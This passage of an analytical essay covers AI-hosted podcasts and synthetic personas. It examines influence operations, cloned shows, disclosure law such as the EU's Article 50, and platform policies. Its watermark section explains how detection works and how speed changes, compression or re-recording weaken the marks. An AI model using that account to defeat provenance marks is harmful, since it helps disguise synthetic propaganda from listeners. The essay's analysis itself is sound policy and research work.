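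The advantage probably came from being early with a subject that had a huge audience waiting, rather than from volume. People were already desperate to know what was in the Epstein files, and no human team could have read them aloud as fast as AI did. But the audience may not have been very attached to the hosts. Downloads averaged over 200,000 a week between the launch and early May. Levy's whole network, which by then included several other shows, was later getting 70,000 a week, according to The Now Podcast's *An AI-Generated Epstein Files Podcast Just Hit 3.5 Million Downloads*. Listeners with a lasting bond would have followed the hosts to the next subject, so these listeners seem to have come mainly for the files.

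Levy has been open about using AI, though The Critic points out that someone distracted during the introduction could miss the disclosure. The hosts call the show a "forensic audit", which suggests that someone qualified has checked the documents. An academic writing in The Conversation argued that a voice loses authority when no one is clearly responsible for what it says. It seems right that listeners should give such a voice less authority, but the downloads show that many were at least willing to listen.

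### Ways round the attention problem

Most producers won't have a subject like Epstein, but they can still avoid the slow work of building an audience by using someone else's.

The crudest method is to copy a trusted show. In April 2026, Podnews' *The company cloning famous podcasts* reported that a new studio had imitated the names and designs of 75 successful history podcasts and filled the copies with short AI episodes. The man who made them later launched Beatline. The presenter of *History of the Germans*, one of the copied shows, worried that people would find the copy first, think it wasn't worth hearing and never try the original.

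That is a different harm from misplaced trust. Regular listeners would notice the wrong voice within seconds, so a copied name and cover can attract newcomers but can't take over the bond that existing fans have with the host. The company that hosted the copies turned off their advertising and then removed them. The maker has not since found a hosting company that will earn him advertising money, and he asks for donations and runs his own hosting. He still went on to publish 2,000 episodes a day. Cutting off revenue usually stops a business, but this works less well when production costs almost nothing.

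Taking over an audience's existing bond with someone requires copying that person. Graphika, a company that analyses online influence campaigns, found more than 140 YouTube channels with deepfakes of journalists, academics and business leaders, including the American television presenter Rachel Maddow. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes these fakes commenting on American politics and world events. A viewer who has trusted Maddow for years might immediately give some of that trust to a convincing fake.

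A producer can also invent a background for an unknown host. Meta's AI assistant Muse, released in September 2026, can research a podcast, record it with artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) counted more than 20 shows there by November. One came from a man calling himself Charles Mayfield, who said he ran a podcast network and had partnered with a university for internships. Podnews asked whether he was real and described a "rabbit-hole of pretence, dishonesty" behind the shows.

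Podnews gave no audience figures for these shows, and 20 is a small number. But the case bears on whether listeners can identify AI hosts by investigating them. A missing biography helped expose Thy, the Sydney radio presenter, but that clue will become less useful because software can write a biography in a few minutes.

Recommendation systems offer a much larger audience than podcast search because they show clips and videos to people who weren't looking for them. The biggest example involves video with synthetic narrators. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 channels, in English and Russian, that mixed real news about the war in Ukraine and other conflicts with invented events. One video falsely reported the complete destruction of the port at Mykolaiv. Five of the channels had AI anchors behind digital news desks.

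The channels had nearly two million subscribers and over 1.8 billion lifetime views, more than a billion of them on one channel. Some of the accounts are much older than the AI videos, and DFRLab suspects that someone repurposed them in 2025, so an unknown share of the views may come from earlier content. Even a tenth of the total would be over a thousand times Beatline's monthly downloads, although a view can be much shorter than a podcast episode. Deezer and YouTube host very different material, but the contrast between them suggests that a platform's recommendations affect reach far more than the volume of uploads does.

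Another way around the problem is to choose a topic so narrow that it has no competition. A podcast called *Durham News Today* released an AI-hosted episode about the pole vaulter Gemma Tutton 17 minutes after Duke University's student newspaper named her its athlete of the week. Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* found that the episode repeated almost all the newspaper's facts, often in the same order. The show is one of at least 433 from a network called The Daily News Now!, whose founder described the examples of copying as errors and a tiny fraction of the output.

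Bill Adair, a journalism professor at Duke, found *Durham News Today* while searching for a podcast by Tutton. He was delighted at first that somebody had made a show about his town, and he assumed it was a local entrepreneur. He worked out the truth from the odd mix of stories. Few listeners have his background in journalism, and those in a town with no other local podcast have nothing to compare it with.

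The network claims millions of listeners a month, a figure Indicator couldn't verify. But a local show may not need many. If 500 people heard a show about the hospital and support for closing it rose by 2 percentage points, that would be ten more people in favour, and fewer than ten a month later. Ten people could matter at a poorly attended public meeting but are unlikely to matter in an election.

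A show made for one listener doesn't have to compete for an audience, because the person who asks for an Audio Overview generally means to play it. The Star's *Mass-produced AI podcasts disrupt a fragile industry* (2025) calls Google's tool the first mass-market podcast generator and describes a wave of startups that followed. Anyone who wants to influence these shows has to get material into their sources or control the software itself. Material may get into the sources by accident. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) warns that language models occasionally link directly to websites that belong to foreign influence operations. If software collecting sources for a briefing picks up one of those sites, the hosts will probably repeat its claims. Controlling the software would be more powerful, because a slight bias in a popular tool's default instructions would reach all of its listeners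 through shows they had requested.

Finally, an advertiser could pay for a clone of the host's voice. Joe Caporoso, president of the sports media company Whistle, told TheWrap that he expects AI to do much of the formulaic work, such as reading advertisements. Some podcasters have already cloned their voices and handed their shows over to AI, according to The Star's *Podcast industry under siege as AI bots flood airways* (2025). There seem to be no published figures yet on how well an advertisement works in a cloned host's voice.

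Using a clone of a host's voice to read advertisements could in theory work very well, since the host already has an audience that feels a bond with them. A campaign could have the voice mention the local hospital by name in each of a hundred towns. But people presumably respond to host-read advertisements partly because they think the host agreed to say those words, and with a clone, the host might never have heard them. A listener who still treats the advertisement as a personal recommendation trusts it more than it deserves, though hosts who value their reputation would have a reason to check what their clones say.

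### AI personas in influence operations

Governments and propagandists have reason to want trusted voices. The documented cases fall into two easily confused groups, hoaxes and hosts. In a hoax, someone fakes a known person's voice to make one false message believable. This relies on trust that already exists, and exposure often destroys that trust. The operator of a host has to keep an audience coming back and tries to build trust over time.

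The campaigns most clearly attributed to a state used hoaxes and short clips. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes a Kremlin-linked campaign that produced nearly 600 pieces of false content after September 2024, some of it with faked voices of journalists and public figures. The campaign used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* reports on AI videos of invented soldiers and rabbis, which Ukrainian investigators attribute to Russia. One video, which claimed that soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas, got 900,000 views. Neither campaign depended on audiences feeling that they knew the speaker.

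The other half of Graphika's investigation covers the closest thing to AI hosts in this field. In May and June 2026, Sadek and Turner found more than 150 accounts that used a recurring set of AI personas to comment on world affairs, gold, technology and finance. One persona appeared on 154 channels. Viewers sometimes left comments and questions for the personas, even though most of the YouTube videos carried a label disclosing the AI. Some viewers apparently treated the personas as someone worth talking to, which is how a parasocial bond might begin.

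Much of the commentary was factual, but it often turned against the West and in favour of China. Sadek and Turner couldn't identify who ran the accounts or confirm that the accounts were connected. The slant might suggest a Chinese operation, but they think money may have motivated some of the accounts. The persona on 154 channels became so familiar from low-effort videos about silver and gold that people turned it into a joke meme, although repetition is supposed to make a persona feel like a friend.

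DFRLab didn't attribute the 26 channels it examined to a state either. It found advertisements on the videos, and the channels switched subjects together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and later Iran, as though someone were testing what drew the most viewers. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* documents another AI-narrated YouTube operation, with more than 29 accounts between March and December 2025. It is hard to tell from outside whether someone makes videos about war and American decline as propaganda or because those subjects get clicks, and the effect on viewers could be the same either way.

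Operators who do work for governments seem interested in lasting personas too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts probably run by staff at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. One report that the operators had ChatGPT polish emphasised building "real, trustworthy and daily life personas" on Facebook. But the accounts posted comments and images, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a more elaborate Russian operation, with its own website of misattributed academic work, also seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

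There is no well-documented public case of a government building a podcast audience around an AI host, or of a synthetic persona demonstrably changing its audience's opinions. Investigators count views, subscribers and comments, but to measure persuasion they would need to compare the audience's opinions with those of similar people who never saw the videos. They also find only the operations that leave traces, so they could have missed a careful one with a modest, loyal audience.

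### The argument over mass persuasion

The Soufan Center argues that generative AI is "hollowing out the information environment" and creating a crisis of authenticity and trust. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, however, found that AI had made campaigns linked to Russia, China and others faster and larger, while the quality and sophistication of their content stayed low.

These positions are closer than they sound, because people who disagree about persuasion can still agree that there is more rubbish. Sceptics about persuasion make two arguments. The first is about attention, which Beatline illustrates well. The second is that people mostly choose voices they already agree with. Someone who subscribes to a channel about the decline of the West probably didn't admire the West beforehand. Even Father Coughlin seems to have moved the vote by only a few points where his signal was strong.

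An older study of human hosts, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *How Kremlin narratives about Ukraine spread (or don’t) on U.S. political podcasts*, gives the sceptics some further support. It found that hosts rarely endorsed the Kremlin's claims. Podcasts had seemed a promising place for Russian propaganda about Ukraine because their audiences were growing and eight in ten people in a survey it cites trusted podcast news at least as much as news from elsewhere. But a propagandist can't exploit that trust if the host won't cooperate. Using an AI host removes that obstacle, but the propagandist then has to do without the human host's audience.

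The current low quality of AI shows is a weaker reason for calm than the shortage of listeners' attention, because it is easier to fix. Podnews' *A podcast listener drowning in a sea of AI-generated shows* describes a Spanish-language biography of the writer Julio Cortázar that includes an AI tool's request, in English, for clarification, and an earlier episode that ends with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that". Clearly nobody had listened before publishing. A producer could fix this by checking a few episodes carefully, and software will get better at catching its own mistakes. One AI-voiced fantasy drama, *The Thieves Guild*, has reached a million downloads. But even better shows would still compete for the same hours of listening.

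The more serious worry is what a host could do once it has an audience. DFRLab argues that accurate reports build credibility, which makes invented ones more convincing. This fits Chmel and colleagues' finding that human creators can shift political views without talking much about politics. A network of sports or weather shows could therefore grow without looking political and gain political influence later. It would still need returning listeners, and Beatline's 2.6 downloads per episode suggest that it has very few.

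Cheap production can also mislead people who feel no bond with a host. DFRLab found near-identical videos on channels with different names. A viewer who sees the same invented attack on three of these channels may reasonably think that three newsrooms have confirmed it. The developer who wants the hospital site could do the same with ten small podcasts under different names, each mentioning that local people have accepted the closure. Together they could make an unpopular plan look settled, even if nobody liked the hosts or listened for long. Campaigners have always been able to fake support like this, but they used to have to find enough people willing to speak.

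Cheap production also harms honest producers, regardless of its effect on persuasion. Over one weekend in April 2026, the Podcast Index, an open directory of podcasts, added 994 new feeds, and Podnews suspected 120 of being spam or gambling. Inception Point seems to have produced 132 new shows in a single day. Someone searching for a show about the hospital has to sort through all this to find the local reporter who went to the meeting.

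Platforms could settle part of the dispute, because they know who watched. More than 200 of the YouTube channels that Graphika identified were already gone when it published. Before removing such a channel, YouTube could stop recommending it to a randomly chosen half of the people who would otherwise have seen it, then survey both halves about the invented events in its videos. Comparing the answers would directly estimate the second term in the formula, which is now estimated almost entirely from people who agreed to take part in an experiment. YouTube would have to leave a known fake up a little longer for the other half, and correct its claims afterwards.

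## What laws and platforms require

A listener who hears an AI host argue for closing the hospital might want to know whether the voice is artificial and whether someone paid for the argument, and if so, who. Most of the new rules deal only with whether the voice is artificial. Payment falls mainly under older laws on advertising, broadcasting and elections, which weren't written with AI hosts in mind.

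### Europe's label for artificial voices

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It gives one set of duties to companies that make AI systems and another to those that publish what the systems produce. A maker such as Google must put a machine-readable mark in the audio and ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. The duty to inform people covers only a genuine two-way exchange, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It would apply when a listener joins the hosts of an Audio Overview to ask a question, but not when the listener plays a recording.

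A publisher has to tell the audience about a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This covers cloned presenters, and in its July guidelines the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a newspaper's cloned podcast presenters discussing the news.

The default voices in an Audio Overview are a harder case, because Google doesn't present them as any particular person. The Commission reads "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist. That makes sense as policy, since an invented presenter can mislead people as easily as a cloned one. But it stretches the meaning of the word a good deal, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind judges. A producer facing a fine could reasonably argue that an invented voice doesn't resemble an existing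 person.

Careful editing doesn't remove the duty to label synthetic voices. Article 50 also requires a label on AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has checked the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception covers only text, so a newspaper whose editor had checked every line of a script could print it without a label, but would still have to label the synthetic voices reading it aloud. This is a little odd, because the editor's check probably does more for accuracy than the label.

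The hidden mark doesn't count as a label, because listeners must be able to notice a label without special tools. The label must reach them by the time they first encounter the content, and the European Commission adds that a notice at the start isn't enough if people are likely to join later. A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 gives more detail. For audio, it calls for a spoken disclaimer in plain language, with reminders in longer recordings, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*.

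Companies that sign the EU's transparency code get an easier way to show that they comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the AI developers that signed. The European Commission's examples of signatories that publish AI-generated content include Lufthansa, Bulgari and Getty Images, but no broadcaster or podcast company.

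The Act has two gaps that matter for AI hosts. It doesn't cover personal use, so an unpaid campaigner could publish a deepfake podcast about the hospital every day without labelling it, while someone who regularly earned money from the same show would have to label it. Publishers also don't have to go back and label anything made before 2 August 2026, which exempts the large back catalogues of the podcast networks.

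The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came in July, just before Article 50 took effect. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. That grace period, which never applied to publishers' labels, has ended.

### Beeps, prefixes and notices elsewhere

China's labelling measures have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require both a notice that people can perceive and hidden metadata. In audio, the notice can be a spoken message or a rhythm at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". It takes about a second and works in any language, but listeners who don't know the convention won't know what the beeps mean.

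The Chinese measures also require platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden metadata and warn their audience if they find any. If a platform finds none but detects other signs of AI, it has to mark the content as suspected AI. European law mostly leaves these steps optional.

India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require a prominent spoken disclosure before synthetic audio that people could mistake for a real person or event. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its labelling duties to businesses that supply AI products and services. A company that only uses someone else's tool to make a programme generally counts as a user and has no such duty. A radio station could therefore have to label its AI presenter in Paris but not in Seoul. In Australia, where Thy presented for six months without disclosure, the commercial radio industry has since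 added disclosure of synthetic presenters to its code of practice.

### Marks inside the file

Provenance marks are signals that software can read, and audio has two main kinds. Signed metadata is a note attached to the file that records how it was made, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound itself. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the EU code combines them because they fail in different ways.

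Metadata can hold a detailed record, but it is easy to lose. Converting the file to another format may strip it, and recording the episode on a phone as it plays aloud will, because the phone makes a new file. A watermark might survive both.

In the simplest type of watermark, the software adds a secret sequence of tiny positive and negative values to the audio. A detector that knows the sequence then calculates

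score = average of (audio sample × matching value in the secret sequence).

Speech has nothing to do with the sequence, so its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer. The watermark's contribution stays the same. Suppose the watermark has a hundredth of the amplitude of the speech, and the recording has 24,000 samples a second. If the samples behave as though they were independent, the random contribution from the speech is typically

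1 ÷ √24,000 ≈ 0.006

after one second, and about 0.002 after ten. The watermark contributes 0.01, so it is hard to distinguish from chance in one second but fairly clear in ten. Modern systems use neural networks to hide and find the pattern, but they too generally work better with more audio.

Cutting an episode in half leaves plenty of the watermark in each half, but speeding it up by 2% is worse for a simple detector because the audio no longer lines up with the secret sequence. MP3 compression removes detail that people can't hear, which is where an inaudible watermark tends to be. Re-recording through a loudspeaker also does damage by adding echo and background noise.

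Developers train watermarks to withstand such changes, with mixed success. In *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine schemes against 22 kinds of distortion, and none survived them all. Developers also have no agreed benchmarks to meet yet, so they will at first rely on their own internal tests, according to Tech Policy Press.

A watermark can help an app label an ordinary upload automatically, but it offers little protection against a determined propagandist, who can damage the mark or use a voice model that doesn't add one. European podcast apps don't have to preserve the marks, though the European Commission encourages distributors to do so.

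Marks also don't help identify who is behind a show. Under the Commission's guidelines, makers should not process information about the creator for marking, because of data protection law. This is sensible for somebody who makes a podcast about their illness, but it also means the mark in a developer's propaganda about the hospital won't identify the developer.

### What Apple, YouTube and Spotify require

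Neither Spotify nor RSS.com, which created the feed, required the Tow Center to disclose the AI in its 2024 Gaetz episode. RSS.com now has disclosure features, according to *AI Disclosure in Podcasting*, a podcast episode that itself uses an AI voice. Podnews' *AI in podcasts* (2026) reported that RSS.com co-founder Alberto Betella has made a six-question guide to help podcasters decide whether to label an episode. The guide bases the decision on the substance of the AI's contribution, not on whether someone used an AI tool.

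Apple has the clearest rule of the large podcast platforms. Under its *Content Requirements*, creators must prominently disclose synthetic voices and AI-generated hosts in both the content and the metadata of every episode and show. The rule applies whether or not the voice resembles a real person and whether or not the creator earns money, so it covers cases that the EU law misses or leaves unclear. Apple can label or remove a show that breaks the rule. Another clause bans using AI to fabricate news stories.

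YouTube's AI disclosure rule is better suited to video than to spoken audio. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI use when it makes a real person appear to say something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, generates a realistic scene that never happened, or creates music that is the main focus of the video. An AI voice that imitates no real person, talking over a still photograph, doesn't obviously fit any of these. Creators also don't have to disclose using AI to write a script or to clone their own voice for a voiceover. A presenter could apparently publish shows written by AI and read by a clone of their own voice without telling the audience.

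In May 2026, YouTube began automatically labeling videos when it detects significant photorealistic AI use, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). It also labels videos carrying C2PA metadata, the industry's main signed record of a file's origin. If the metadata shows that a video is fully AI-generated, the creator can't remove the label, so honest toolmakers can include this metadata to keep creators from removing it. But a label alone doesn't affect whether YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

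Spotify has concentrated on impersonation. It removes podcasts that copy another creator's voice or likeness without permission, even if the uploader calls the result an "AI version", according to Spotify's *Podcast content that impersonates another creator’s likeness*. Some parody is exempt. Spotify acts on claims, so somebody has to notice the clone and report it. The policy protects a well-known presenter fairly well, but a listener can't use it against an invented host who copies nobody.

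Spotify also announced "Verified by Spotify" badges for podcasts in May 2026. Its *Building a More Trusted Podcast Experience for Creators and Listeners* bases eligibility on sustained listening, good standing and evidence that listeners aren't bots. None of these criteria requires the presenter to be human. A popular AI show might therefore qualify while a new local reporter with 40 listeners wouldn't, although Spotify says it reviews shows for authenticity.

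Spotify has come closer to labelling AI performers in music than in podcasts. Spotify (2026) describes an AI Persona badge for artists' profiles, which concerns whether the artist is human. Its podcast announcement contained no equivalent for hosts. So Spotify's position on the question Tow raised has changed less than the number of new badges suggests.

An AI label shown on one service can also be missing from another. In May 2026, Barrett Media (2026) tracked a three-minute Inception Point AI episode about petrol prices across several services. Spreaker, where the company had uploaded it, displayed a clear AI label. Spotify, Apple Podcasts and iHeartRadio showed only a disclaimer at the bottom of the description, even though iHeart owns Spreaker.

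### Who paid for the message

American broadcasting rules much older than AI hosts require a radio station that is paid to air something to announce that it is sponsored and by whom. For paid programmes on politics or controversial public issues, the station must also keep a list of the sponsoring organisation's leaders for the public to inspect. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces these rules, which apply to radio stations whether the presenter is human or synthetic, but not to podcasts.

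The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, including those in podcast advertisements. Its endorsement guides require a speaker to disclose a payment or other connection that the audience wouldn't expect. The guides count as an endorser anyone who only appears to be an individual, which fits an AI host. Disclosing the payment doesn't excuse a false endorsement, such as an AI host's claim to have slept better on a sponsor's mattress. The FTC has also banned testimonials by people who don't exist.

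The FCC's best-known action on AI voices concerned telephone calls, not podcasts. In February 2024, shortly after voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice, it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. Later that year it proposed that political advertisements on radio and television, but not podcasts, should disclose AI-generated content. Brendan Carr, who voted against the proposal, became chairman in January 2025, and it seems to have gone no further.

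A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning those who look human but aren't recognisable real people. The penalty for a first violation is $1,000. But the law exempts audio advertisements, so it doesn't require a notice when an invented voice sells a product on a podcast. If trust in a host comes largely from the voice, this exemption is hard to defend.

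Since October 2025, a separate EU regulation has required paid political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. It covers paid messages designed to influence an election or a legislative or regulatory process, including a local one.

### One local podcast under two sets of rules

Suppose a group funded by a property developer pays a small company to make a daily local news podcast. The two hosts are AI voices with invented names. They mostly discuss roadworks and football, but a couple of times a week they mention that the local hospital loses four million a year and can't go on. The show doesn't disclose that the hosts are AI or who funds it. Such a show could easily find listeners. Indicator reported in February 2026 that Daily News Now's AI podcasts topped search results for local news.

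In an EU country, the company is a professional publisher. If the Commission's reading of "existing" is right, realistic invented presenters are deepfakes, so the company must label them aloud at the start, and again if people are likely to join partway through. Any listener can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow EU rules. The EU's AI Office would deal with the software maker only in certain cases, such as when that maker also built the underlying model.

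It is harder to say whether the podcast must disclose who paid for it. If the regional parliament is about to vote on the hospital closure, the podcast may well count as political advertising, which must name its sponsor. If the closure is an ordinary management decision by a health authority, the podcast may not count. EU consumer law bans disguised advertising, but it mainly covers the promotion of products, and the podcast isn't selling one.

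In the United States, the company appears to have no federal duty to disclose that the voices are AI-generated. California has passed a law requiring large AI developers to put hidden disclosures in the audio their systems make, but that duty falls on the developers, not on the company. The FCC's sponsorship rules would apply if a radio station took money to air the show, but not while it remained a podcast. The FTC could act against a deceptive commercial endorsement, but a campaign about a public decision doesn't fit that category well. Election law might require a disclaimer if the hosts were paid to tell people how to vote.

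An American radio station paid to air the show would therefore have to name the sponsor but probably wouldn't have to mention AI, while a European podcaster would probably have to mention AI but might not have to name the sponsor. American listeners would learn more about the reasons to doubt the show because they would know who paid for it.

On Apple Podcasts, the company would have to disclose the AI voices in either place. If it didn't, Apple could remove the show, but only if Apple noticed. A listener has no regulator to turn to when a platform doesn't enforce its own guidelines.

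A show could follow all of these rules and still hide a good deal. The notice might name the sponsor as "Neighbours for Better Health", and a listener would have to investigate further to find the developer. No rule described here would make the company reveal its choice of source documents or its instructions to the software, such as telling the hosts never to discuss ambulance times.

### Free speech, disability and small producers

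Compulsory labels make people say something they would rather not say. In the United States this is a constitutional problem, because courts treat compelled statements as a restriction on speech and are especially protective of political speech. The worry exists in Europe too. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) argued for applying Article 50 flexibly and in line with the principles of necessity and proportionality. A technology industry association whose members would bear much of the cost published the paper on its website, but these principles don't matter only to large companies.

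The EU allows evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work to carry a lighter notice that doesn't spoil it. Satire would suffer if every joke had to be interrupted to disclose that a politician's voice was cloned. However, the ordinary rule applies when a programme is both creative and informative. A comedy news podcast with a cloned minister could fall under that rule, and its makers would have to guess in advance whether it did.

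A notice that a voice is artificial doesn't identify the speaker, so a nurse who fears losing their job could still use a synthetic voice to criticise the hospital's managers anonymously. A rule requiring every podcaster to publish a real name would identify the nurse. This is a good reason to require a name only when payment is involved, so that the rule covers the developer's group but not the nurse.

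For some people, a synthetic voice is the only practical way to present a show. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may use a clone built from old recordings, and having to call that voice fake would be insulting and misleading, since the words are their own. The European Commission exempts this kind of assistive technology from machine-readable marking because it doesn't change the meaning of what the person is saying. YouTube's exception for cloning your own voice would cover many such presenters. Apple's rule has no stated exception, but presenters could word the disclosure in an accurate and dignified way, such as "I speak with a synthetic version of my own voice."

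Small producers complain about the cost of complying. Adding a label takes little work, but working out whether Article 50 applies can be a burden. The European Commission expects publishers that haven't signed the code to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and a two-person podcast won't have a lawyer to do that. A standard sentence that regulators accepted in advance would remove most of the difficulty.

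The EU also caps the fines. The general maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A producer with a turnover of €200,000 could pay at most €6,000. The lower cap protects honest local podcasters from ruin, but a network taking in €5,000 a year in donations would risk no more than €150 per fine, even if it published thousands of unlabelled episodes a day.
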